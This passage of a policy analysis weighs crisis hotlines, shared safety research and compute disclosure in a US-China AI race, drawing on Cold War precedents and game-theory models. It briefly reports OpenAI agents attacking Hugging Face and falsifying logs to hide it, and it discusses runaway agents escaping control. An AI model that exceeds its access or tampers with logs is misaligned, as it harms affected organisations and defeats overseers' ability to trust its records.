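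Eight agreements are a very small sample, and the difference in lifespan is less impressive than it looks in the table. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years and the INF Treaty 32, far longer than any current AI system will be in use. New START had a fixed term. Open Skies was a confidence-building measure, yet both main members left it within 20 years after it took effect. Its flights over military bases were more intrusive than a telephone line, and the United States complained that Russia was restricting them. This suggests that an agreement's chance of survival depends less on whether it is a treaty or a channel than on how much its members have to accept.

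If that is right, a measure's long life may show only that it constrained very little. The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles before it ended. Suppose a cap prevents 10 units of harm a year for 30 years, while a hotline prevents one unit a year for 60. The cap prevents 300 units in total and the hotline 60, although the hotline lasts twice as long. For AI, the record therefore suggests that a channel can probably survive a hostile decade, but that governments shouldn't count on it as a substitute for a limit.

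A hotline can also survive without being used. In November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, a Kremlin spokesman said that the special line between the U.S. and Russian presidents existed but was not in use. Even a working hotline can correct a misunderstanding only after someone suspects one. The line was working in November 1983, when some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a nuclear attack. Historians disagree about how frightened Moscow was, but nobody in Washington sent a reassuring message, because nobody there knew that one was needed.

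A crisis channel helps least when a government intends to attack. In February 2022, Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops on Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer by the deadline and invaded within two weeks. Its silence was informative, as in the hospital example, but came too late to help Ukraine much.

### Calls that China did not take

China's record raises a more immediate doubt about crisis channels than Russia's. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The collision killed the Chinese pilot and forced the American crew to land on the island. The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but senior Chinese officials did not take the US ambassador's calls for hours, and China held the crew for 11 days.

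In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. China had already cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in late 2023.

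Some calls did get through. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. Unlike during Able Archer, someone noticed the misreading in time. The calls also took place between crises, when Beijing risked little by answering.

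Analysts offer several explanations for the unanswered calls, with different implications for AI. Chinese officers may have no authority to speak until the leadership has agreed on a position. An agreement could largely solve that problem by letting duty staff acknowledge a notice and ask factual questions without approval. Better procedures would do little about two other explanations, that Beijing treats contact as a reward for good behaviour or that it believes a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

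An AI channel might work better. In 2001 and 2023, Beijing had an embarrassing event to explain or a grievance to press, and talking would have eased the pressure on Washington. If an American AI agent were loose in a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would badly want to know how to stop it. Washington would then be more tempted to stay silent, since it might not want to admit that an American company had lost control, and it could leave a call from Beijing unanswered.

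### What carries over to AI incidents

Regular use is the easiest feature of the Cold War channels to copy. Operators tested the hotline every hour, naval officers met every year, and the risk reduction centres exchanged routine notices whether relations were good or bad. An AI channel could carry monthly tests and minor incident reports, so that its staff would know the procedures and each other before a serious event. The naval talks also benefited from being between professionals who faced the same dangers. Engineers who have dealt with runaway agents might hold similar talks, if their governments allowed it.

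Attribution is harder for AI incidents than it was for President Johnson, who knew whose aircraft he was describing because he had sent them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but the company concluded only on 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). After an attack on a Chinese hospital, a similar delay would leave Beijing trying to work out what a week of silence meant.

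VOA reports that the agents also tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Logs are what a government would most want to send as proof of an accident, so agents that cause an incident could also corrupt the best evidence that it was unintended. This strengthens the case for keeping records where an agent cannot alter them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction but sees no clear way for Washington or Beijing to show the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

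A two-stage notice would help with the delay. Within hours, a government could say that an incident might involve one of its companies and that it was investigating, then send evidence later. In the hospital example, the first notice would do little to persuade Beijing, but it would prevent the jump to 73 percent that comes with silence. The first notice could not count as an admission of blame, or officials would wait until they were sure before sending it.

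Governments owned the ships and missiles of the Cold War, but companies will hold most of the facts about an AI incident. Triolo therefore argues that both countries first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California has such a law, which gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fifteen days is far too long in a crisis, because a company could wait two weeks before telling the government. Yuyuan Tantian reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested his state could act before the federal government to build trust and institutions with China. That could help with reporting rules, because most of the leading American developers are based in California, but a state government can't speak for Washington in an emergency.

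Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Holding companies responsible gives them a reason to prevent accidents, but it could also lead them to delay reporting the ones that happen. Lighter penalties for companies that report quickly would reduce this problem. Beijing may also reject the distinction between a company's mistake and its government's, particularly if the company does military work.

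Each notice would also reveal information. If one side reported that an agent had got through a well-defended network, the other would learn how capable an unreleased model is and which defences it can beat. The same trade-off between assurance and secrecy divided negotiators over inspections in 1963, though a notice reveals much less than an inspector could see. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

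### The value of a channel in each kind of race

A crisis channel changes what each side believes about an event, but not what it stands to gain from racing. Its value therefore depends less on the kind of race than the value of a cap would, although its weak points vary a good deal from one kind of race to another.

| Race structure | Value of a crisis channel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive prize | Modest | The leader may hide incidents that reveal its strength |
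| Shared hazard | Modest to high | It warns of danger without slowing anyone |
| Misperceived | High | An unanswered call confirms the fear |
| Fast-copy | Modest | Too many people can cause an incident |
| Sabotage-prone | Potentially the highest | An attacker can claim an accident |

In a decisive-prize race, a crisis channel can keep an accident from becoming a war without slowing the race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship can bear. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. A channel suits these conditions because neither side has to give up its hopes of winning.

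In a shared-hazard race, a crisis channel is useful mainly because it provides information about the risks. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without a system of notices, there will be no record of cases to show how the risks develop. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms gain from pacing together once the hazard reaches 0.10 a year. If they believed it was 0.08 and a series of honest reports showed it was 0.12, they would have reason to agree to slow down. But leaders could also cite the channel as proof that they had dealt with the problem, which might delay stronger measures.

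The case for crisis channels is clearer in a misperceived race. If a state puts the chance that its rival will hold back at 45 percent, a few honest notices and prompt answers might raise that estimate to 55 percent, which is enough to change its decision in the stag hunt. One refused call could lower it again. Because the sides misread more than incidents, officials would also need to use the dialogue to explain their plans. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

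In a fast-copy contest, the agent behind an incident may be a downloaded model run by someone neither government can identify. Bessent has complained of cyberattacks that use Chinese models. A US-China channel would let Beijing say it was not responsible and help find the attacker, but it would leave out the many other countries where such attacks could start or do damage. The Australian breach, for example, would not have been an incident between the United States and China.

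The stakes are highest in a race prone to sabotage, where a frightened state could mistake an escaped AI agent for the start of an attack on its AI programme. An answered call might then prevent a war. But a real saboteur could also use the line to disguise an attack, by disabling a rival's data centre and apologising for a runaway agent. Nuclear rivals rarely had such a plausible excuse, because missiles seldom launch by accident. If Beijing and Washington both know the excuse is available, they may stop believing it even when it is true, so in this race the line is of little use without records that the other side can check.

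## Sharing AI safety research between rivals

Sharing safety research might prevent an accident, whereas a crisis channel can help explain one after it happens. A method that keeps an AI agent inside its test environment should work as well for Chinese developers as for American ones. But the same method may also make the agent more useful, so sharing it could strengthen a rival.

Much safety research is already public, so an agreement to share matters mostly for the research that companies and governments keep private, which tends to be more sensitive.

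### What each kind of research gives away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest screening a project by whether it would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the country that shares it, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software. They found it easier for rivals to cooperate on research into verification and shared protocols than on evaluations or infrastructure such as a joint computing cluster, whose chips could also train dangerous systems.

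The table applies their reasoning to four kinds of safety research.

| Research | Help in building stronger systems | Safest part to share |
|---|---|---|
| Incident lessons | Little | Common definitions and reporting formats |
| Security practice | Little | General standards for protecting models |
| Evaluation methods | Little or a lot, depending on the subject | Tests for false or biased content |
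| Alignment techniques | Often a lot | Ways to test systems that monitor AI |

Secrecy is the main problem in sharing incident lessons and security practices. Existing incident databases rely on news articles, so companies' private reports would add a great deal, but they could reveal what an unreleased model can do. Companies also can't disclose their own defences, but Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could still work together on standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Countries already develop encryption standards together through the international standards body ISO, while each keeps its own systems secret.

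Sharing evaluation methods can help a rival build more capable AI, because evaluators often need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and developers can use these to improve their own models. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that a test of how well a system assists cyberattacks could also help train it to assist them. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects from the official US-China dialogue would therefore be safer if it began with less sensitive subjects, such as testing models in several languages, where each side has expertise that the other needs.

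Alignment techniques, which make a system act as its developers intend, are the hardest to separate from capability. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a safety method that also improves performance, though they don't assess alignment as a separate area. According to RAND, even research meant only to explain how AI systems work has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. The resulting systems were easier to build for developers short of chips, including those in China, but they were no safer.

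### What faster safety progress does to the race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the safety threshold rises at speed g, pacing together is worthwhile once the yearly hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β). With α − β = 0.2, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers this cutoff from 0.10 to 0.04 a year. At the higher speed, pacing firms can advance almost as fast as racing ones, so they give up less by holding back.

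If α = 0.5, the second cutoff, above which universal racing stops being an equilibrium, falls from 0.25 to 0.10, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15. Firms facing a hazard of 0.06 can also now sustain joint pacing, which they could not do before.

Fudenberg and Koh take g as given and don't model sharing. Treating shared research as a rise in g is an interpretation, and it requires a continuing programme that makes safety work faster. A single transfer of existing results would lift the threshold once, which would give more time but leave both cutoffs unchanged. A rise in g from 0.5 to 0.8 also means that safety work goes 60 percent faster. Bucknall and colleagues report that Americans without foreign co-authors do most AI safety research, so that is a lot to expect from pooling research with China.

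Very fast safety progress might not end the race either. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, both cutoffs fall towards zero as g approaches one. But if the hazard rises linearly with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that the racing equilibrium can survive however close g gets to one. When safety research nearly keeps up, a race pulls ahead of it only slowly, so the danger of racing shrinks along with the gain. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and a discount rate of 0.3, their formulas imply that racing always remains an equilibrium if each year's worth of full-speed development beyond the threshold adds no more than 0.05 to the yearly hazard.

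A small extension of the model shows why screening matters. If the maximum speed of development is m instead of one, the first cutoff becomes (m − g)(α − β). Suppose shared research raises g from 0.5 to 0.8 but also raises m from 1 to 1.6. The cutoff then rises from 0.10 to 0.16, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The research lowers the cutoff only if it adds more to the speed of safety than to the speed of capability, which here means keeping m below 1.3.

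### When developers spend the safety gain

People sometimes take more risk when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Seat belts and bicycle helmets can have this effect, though it usually cancels only part of the benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how competition could make the effect stronger for AI. In its scenario, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company, but a few years later the systems on the market are as dangerous as before.

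In a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, developers trade safety against performance. After a safety breakthrough, a system with the same performance is safer. But to beat its rivals, a developer can instead build a more powerful system at the level of risk it already accepted, or accept more risk.

When developers care somewhat about safety and have been holding back performance because of it, better safety methods can lead them to build more powerful systems, which adds risk. If they were already building the most powerful systems they could, better safety methods reduce the risk. Modeling Cooperation conclude that when developers are fairly careful, only large safety improvements are sure to help. They think an improvement is unlikely to increase the total risk, because their model produces this result only under two restrictive assumptions.

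In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that such reversals play a wider role in a race between two states. Each state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1 and measures the enmity between the two states.

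In one example, e is 0.3, one state starts ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the strongest version carries a risk above about 20 percent, the states can settle on a cautious equilibrium in which both wait while one is behind and use the weaker version if the follower catches up. If the strongest version's risk is below about 17 percent, both always deploy the strongest version they can. A safety advance that cuts that risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes a disaster more likely over the whole race. Further advances reduce the danger again, because the states have no riskier version left to switch to.

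Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety research more likely to reduce the total risk, since very hostile states will probably deploy the strongest version anyway. The sharp reversal occurs partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. Real developers can adjust performance more gradually, so competition seems more likely to erode the benefit of shared research than to reverse it.

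Pacing firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also use the whole safety gain to move faster, speeding up by 60 percent when g rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This is safe in their model because firms can see the safety threshold and no harm occurs below it. The other two models have no such threshold, and each increase in performance can add risk. Sharing safety research is therefore more likely to help if the rivals also agree on a performance limit that rises only as safety improves.

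### Nuclear locks and present-day exchanges

In the early 1960s, the United States gave its main Cold War enemy, the Soviet Union, basic designs for permissive action links. These locks prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a secret code. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States could share them because both sides clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

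The precedent of sharing nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union supports sharing AI security measures more strongly than sharing alignment techniques. The locks made Soviet weapons safer without making them more powerful. They could also delay a launch, which gave commanders a reason not to fit them. An alignment technique can make an AI system more useful to an army or a company, so sharing it may strengthen a rival. However, developers are keen to adopt a technique that improves their product.

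Later exchanges required more access. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests. American nuclear laboratories then exchanged methods for preventing accidents and theft with Russian laboratories from 1994 to 2005, and with Chinese laboratories from 1994 to 1999. The Chinese exchange ended amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear weapon designs. AI exchanges could end the same way, particularly if engineers visit each other's laboratories.

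American and Chinese scientists already collaborate on AI research more than scientists from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. Both countries also took part in the 2024 International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a joint review of the evidence by 30 countries.

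Governments have done much less. U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* says policy-level cooperation has since collapsed, while research links have proved resilient. It argues that Washington's renaming of "safety" institutions marks a real change of direction, because "safety" implies a danger both sides share, while "security" implies an advantage to maximise.

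The two governments discussed the subject again at the May 2026 summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies able to test models, define thresholds and authorise further work. Screening safety research would need the same expertise, since a diplomat can't easily tell whether a method would also improve a rival's models.

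RAND has suggested preparing for cooperation before the politics allow much of it. Its proposal, summarised in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), has five lines of effort, based on the premise that keeping the option of engagement open serves American interests. The case for preparing early is the same as for verification research. Officials could, for example, decide in advance which safety methods they would release after a serious accident, so that they don't have to screen them in a hurry when one happens.

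### The verdict for each kind of race

| Race structure | Value of sharing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive prize | Low to modest | May shorten the leader's lead |
| Shared hazard | High | Developers may spend the gain on performance |
| Misperceived | Modest | Doesn't reveal whether the rival would stop |
| Fast-copy | Modest | Capability gains also spread widely |
| Sabotage-prone | Mixed | Joint work gives an attacker access |

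Sharing safety research is most valuable in a shared-hazard race, because making one side's system safer also protects the other. In such a race, alignment techniques are worth sharing even if they also improve capabilities somewhat, provided they improve safety more. Lessons from incidents and security standards are easier to share but probably do less to raise g.

In a misperceived race, sharing useful research is better evidence of goodwill than making a statement, because the government that shares it gives up something valuable. But a government can share safety methods and keep racing, so its rival learns little about whether that government would accept a limit.

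The leader gives up less by sharing safety research when rivals can copy quickly, since they would soon have copied much of it anyway. Security practices are the best thing to share, because neither the US nor the Chinese government wants criminals to steal a dangerous model. Sharing them may also be politically easier. Hass and Chan note in *Can the US and China Cooperate on AI* that before the May summit, US Treasury officials named security and threats from non-state actors as areas for cooperation.

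Joint work is riskier between states that might sabotage each other. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. Shared security standards would also make cyberattacks harder, though Delaney warns that a frightened state might use missiles instead.

The leader in a decisive-prize race has the strongest reason to refuse, because sharing may mainly help the follower catch up. Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model gives an idea of when sharing would still benefit the leader. Suppose both states keep racing, the winner takes the whole prize, and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning. Sharing halves its lead, which cuts that chance to 73 percent. If sharing also lowers the winner's risk of losing control from 15 to 10 percent, the leader gains as long as catastrophe is at least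 1.8 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If risk compensation leaves that risk at 14 percent, catastrophe has to be about 12 times as bad.

Stafford and colleagues find that a follower catching up raises the shared risk if the two states are only moderately hostile or the follower was too far behind to compete. But if they are very hostile and the follower is close, it may cut corners to win, and catching up makes it more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) asked whether people in such a race respond mainly to the risk, their attitude to risk or their position, and its title suggests the answer is position. China is only about six months behind the United States, so catching up could make it more careful if relations are bad enough.

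*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models subsidies for computing power and finds that, under many assumptions, subsidizing a less careful developer is better than subsidizing a careful one, because the careful developer gives up less safety to keep up. Safety research that lowers a rival's costs might work similarly, although a computing subsidy is easier to use for performance than most safety research is.

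The leader could also ask for something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. Both sides can have reason to keep such a pact without outside enforcement. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only at some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

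## Making compute and internal capabilities visible

Verification checks whether a rival is keeping an agreement, but compute transparency doesn't require an agreement. A government can order its own developers to disclose what compute they have, then decide who may see the information. Supporters expect this information to calm a race in which competitors act partly on guesses. Game theorists have found that information can do this, but can also make a race more dangerous.

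### What a rule could reveal, and to whom

Transparency rules can cover four kinds of information. The table lists the public and the rival in one column because officials in Beijing can read anything a company publishes in California.

| Information | What a government can see | What the public and the rival can see |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Whatever it orders owners to register | Many of the largest sites |
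| How large training runs are | Runs above a legal threshold | Outside estimates |
| What unreleased models can do | Confidential risk summaries, in California | Little before release |
| How much AI research is automated | Mostly what companies volunteer | Figures that companies choose to publish |

Rivals also spy, so some of what companies tell their own government in confidence will probably reach them.

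### How knowing the gap can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model of teams trading safety for speed to compare races in which the teams know different amounts about each other. Suppose there are two teams, each with a random capability between 0 and μ. The team with the higher capability minus its safety level, s, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both teams. Suppose also that μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

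If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε. A win is worth s, so the gain is sε. The loss is ε/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway and now does so with a less safe system. The gain and loss balance at s = 1/2, where the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/2. Weaker teams take fewer safety precautions because they are more likely to be behind.

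If the leader and the follower know each other's capabilities, the follower can overtake only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. The leader therefore reduces its safety to the size of that gap. The follower could then win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has nothing to gain. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90 percent.

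| Capabilities | Neither team knows any | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Average over all pairs | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger is lowest when no team knows even its own capability. This result is a poor guide to disclosure policy because AI companies already test their own systems. Policymakers need to compare the last two columns, which have the same average risk. Telling the two teams about each other's capability makes close races much more dangerous and uneven ones much safer.

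Other assumptions change the average. If μ is 2, so that capability matters more and skimping on safety matters less, the same equations show disclosure raising the average risk from 33 percent, when each team knows only its own capability, to 42 percent, when both teams know both capabilities. If μ is 1 but enmity is half as strong, disclosure lowers the average from 56 to 42 percent. The case against disclosing capability to a rival is therefore strongest when the two sides are hostile and close in capability.

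### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. A state that leads by k wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where m measures how decisive a lead is, separately from the size of the prize. A lead of 0.3 gives a 65 percent chance of winning if m is 2, and an 86 percent chance if m is 6.

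Public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only when m is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch happens at m = 6. When luck matters a lot, two evenly matched states that can see each other's capabilities know that cutting corners will only slightly improve their chances of winning, so both become more careful. States that can't see their rivals' capabilities adjust more slowly.

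It's hard to say where AI falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to be decisive when a technology builds on an existing one and researchers know how effort turns into results. Both conditions partly hold for AI. New models build on older ones, and Fist and colleagues note that Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how capability rises with compute and data. But Chinese developers have stayed about six months behind American ones with a small fraction of the compute, so extra resources don't produce a lead very reliably.

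The historical examples are also mixed. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that public information might have prevented the American build-up. However, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned the real Soviet number.

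Sputnik is a better example of information doing harm. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority. He sped it up after the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed how close the two countries were. By the time the United States launched its first satellite, four months after Sputnik, a space race had begun.

### When secrecy breaks restraint

Disclosure looks more attractive when the two sides are trying to hold back together. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms hold back because a breach would start a race. The threat of a race is a weaker deterrent if each firm keeps its new models secret for L years before releasing them. A firm that secretly speeds up from the pace of safety work, g, to full speed, 1, builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond.

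With the figures used earlier (α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5), a discount rate of 0.3 and a yearly hazard of 0.15 above the safety threshold, pacing is worth 5 times a firm's current yearly profit. Their formula makes secret racing worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1L) times that profit, where L is the lag in years. With no lag, racing is worth only 4 times the profit, so the firm paces. The two options are equal at a lag of about 1.8 years, and the firm does better by racing secretly if the lag is longer.

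| Yearly hazard | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None, because firms race anyway |
| 0.105 | 2 months |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

ChinaTalk allowed about two months for the time American laboratories keep models in-house. With these invented figures, a lag that short would undermine pacing only if the hazard were between 0.10 and 0.105. The effect could be much larger if companies kept their best models private for longer, or if AI systems sped up research. If progress became ten times faster, a two-month lag would hide as much progress as a 20-month lag does now. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, follow their internal work.

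Slow news about a rival can do harm when firms are trying to end a race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop for good, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to learn of its stop and follow in time. If the delay is short and both firms are known to be rational, they always stop eventually.

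The result is more complicated when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If firms learn quickly about a stop, a rational rival will soon respond to one, which makes stopping first more attractive. But a firm also loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest increase in transparency can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and a larger increase can restore it. Clark concludes that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their development, along with tools for verifying that information.

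Information about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the rivals can respond to what they see. In the one-off races modeled by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu, each side chooses its safety level once, and information shows it where it stands in a contest that nobody can call off. In the pacing model, each side watches the other and can punish a breach, which gives both a reason to hold back. Without an agreed limit, or at least a credible prospect of mutual restraint, disclosure to a rival will work more like information in the one-off races.

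An evaluator could report whether a company's strongest internal model is within an agreed limit without publishing the model's test scores. A rival would learn whether the company had kept its promise, but much less about how close the race was.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once the compute used to train a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, or once it is clear that it will. The Commission publishes a list of these models, and regulators can request technical details that the public doesn't see. The Act mainly covers models offered in Europe, so a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research may fall outside it. The Commission is a third kind of audience for this information, since it is neither the government of the leading developers nor their main rival.

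California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires more disclosure about models used inside the laboratories. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York and Illinois have also adopted frontier AI laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

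A government can learn little from any of this about how far AI systems have taken over AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, finds that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, and that the early transparency laws don't focus on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how AI systems are driving research inside the laboratories. This position is welcome from a leading developer, but a company that publishes voluntarily can choose the measures that suit it.

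Two federal bills would fill part of the gap. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have developers send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, comes closest to the fourth kind of visibility because it would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research.

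Fist and colleagues would make most of this information public, including companies' progress in automating research, but would legally require companies to publish only information about risk management. They think the danger of helping China is manageable, because the leading companies in both countries probably already know the industry-wide technical trends. If so, publishing those trends would do little harm but would also do little to change what either side believes about the race. A rival would learn more from company-level figures, and Fist and colleagues accept that some details of new breakthroughs should stay private.

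### What outsiders already know, and what compute misses

Outsiders can already find many large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding about three million frontier AI chips, or 15 percent of the world's total. Ownership is easier to establish than location, since Epoch AI has traced most frontier AI chips to a company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner.

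Satellite images and power data show roughly how much computing a site could do, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, or how good the model is.

Training compute, even if known exactly, is an increasingly poor measure of capability, because developers need less and less of it to reach the same level and can use distillation to give a small model some of a large one's abilities. Comparing chips would also have overstated America's lead in the current race, which is short despite its large advantage in compute.

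A model's capability can also rise without further training. The start-up Intology built software that organises the work of existing models so they can carry out research. According to Clark, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 34.1 percent on PostTrainBench, a test of how well an AI system can improve another model, but 44.7 percent with Intology's software. A compute threshold would miss this gain. The test is also a useful public sign of automation, because scores have risen from a best of only 9.9 percent in September 2025.

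Regulators could rely more on tests of unreleased models and on measures of automated research. These are better guides to danger than compute, but a rival could also learn much more from them.

### What disclosure can cost

Publishing the address of a large data centre reveals little that satellite images don't. A list of the sites that hold the strongest unreleased models would be far more useful to a thief or saboteur. Confidential reports to government carry some of the same risk, because an office that stores every leading developer's secrets is an obvious target for spies.

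A rival may also learn from disclosure that it is losing. In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, a wide gap makes the race safer because the follower has less chance of winning by cutting corners. But Emery-Xu and colleagues deliberately leave out the danger that a state will attack to stop its rival from gaining power. They cite Bas and Coe, who found that when a state was acquiring a new weapon, its rival's estimate of when the weapon would be ready predicted preventive war better than the existence of the programme did. A report on automated research could give a rival such an estimate.

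States may also refuse to disclose even when secrecy is dangerous. Meirowitz and Sartori argue that states hide their military capabilities to get better terms in negotiations, even when this makes war more likely. A government could therefore find it much easier to require reports from its own companies than to get comparable reports from a rival.

### The verdict for each kind of race

| Race structure | Disclosure to one's own government | Disclosure to the rival |
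|---|---|---|
| Decisive prize | Useful, if the government keeps it secret | Risky when the race is close |
| Shared hazard | High value | High value when tied to a limit |
| Misperceived | Useful for correcting one's own fears | High value if the facts are reassuring |
| Fast-copy | Modest | Low value, and may speed up copying |
| Sabotage-prone | Useful, but leaks are dangerous | Harmful if it reveals targets or timing |

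Disclosure to one's own government is useful in all five structures, mainly because a government that knows little about its country's laboratories can't judge whether to slow them down, protect them or prepare the public for what they are building. Apart from leaks, the biggest danger is that officials will respond to news of progress by racing harder. For example, a president who learned that American companies were close to automating AI research might order a crash programme.

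These reports can also support restraint between companies in the same country. If two American developers agreed to pace themselves, a federal evaluator could watch both and warn each if the other broke the agreement, without passing on their technical secrets. The reports would not shorten the lag that China faces, so they can't sustain pacing between the United States and China.

The case for letting each side see some of the other's internal work is strongest in a shared-hazard race with an agreed limit. In a decisive-prize race without a limit, the United States and China are close enough in AI capabilities that disclosure could encourage both to cut corners on safety, particularly if relations are hostile.

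In a misperceived race, a government that is holding back can gain a great deal by disclosing enough to prove it. Disclosure by a government that is racing would confirm its rival's fears, and a government that suddenly stopped publishing would probably do the same. Disclosure can also correct a government's mistakes about its own position, though the missile build-up after 1961 suggests that a programme may continue after the fear that started it has gone.

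In a race where rivals copy each other quickly, they will soon see most capabilities in released models, so disclosing them early mainly gives copiers a head start. In a race where sabotage is likely, a state should avoid revealing where its data centres are or when it expects its next breakthrough. It could still let a trusted evaluator confirm that its development had slowed, which would give its rival less reason to attack.

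## Chip export controls

Of the five policies, only chip export controls are meant to hold a rival back, so their value depends especially heavily on the kind of race. A longer American lead could allow more time to make AI safe, or it could convince Beijing that it has to catch up no matter the consequences.

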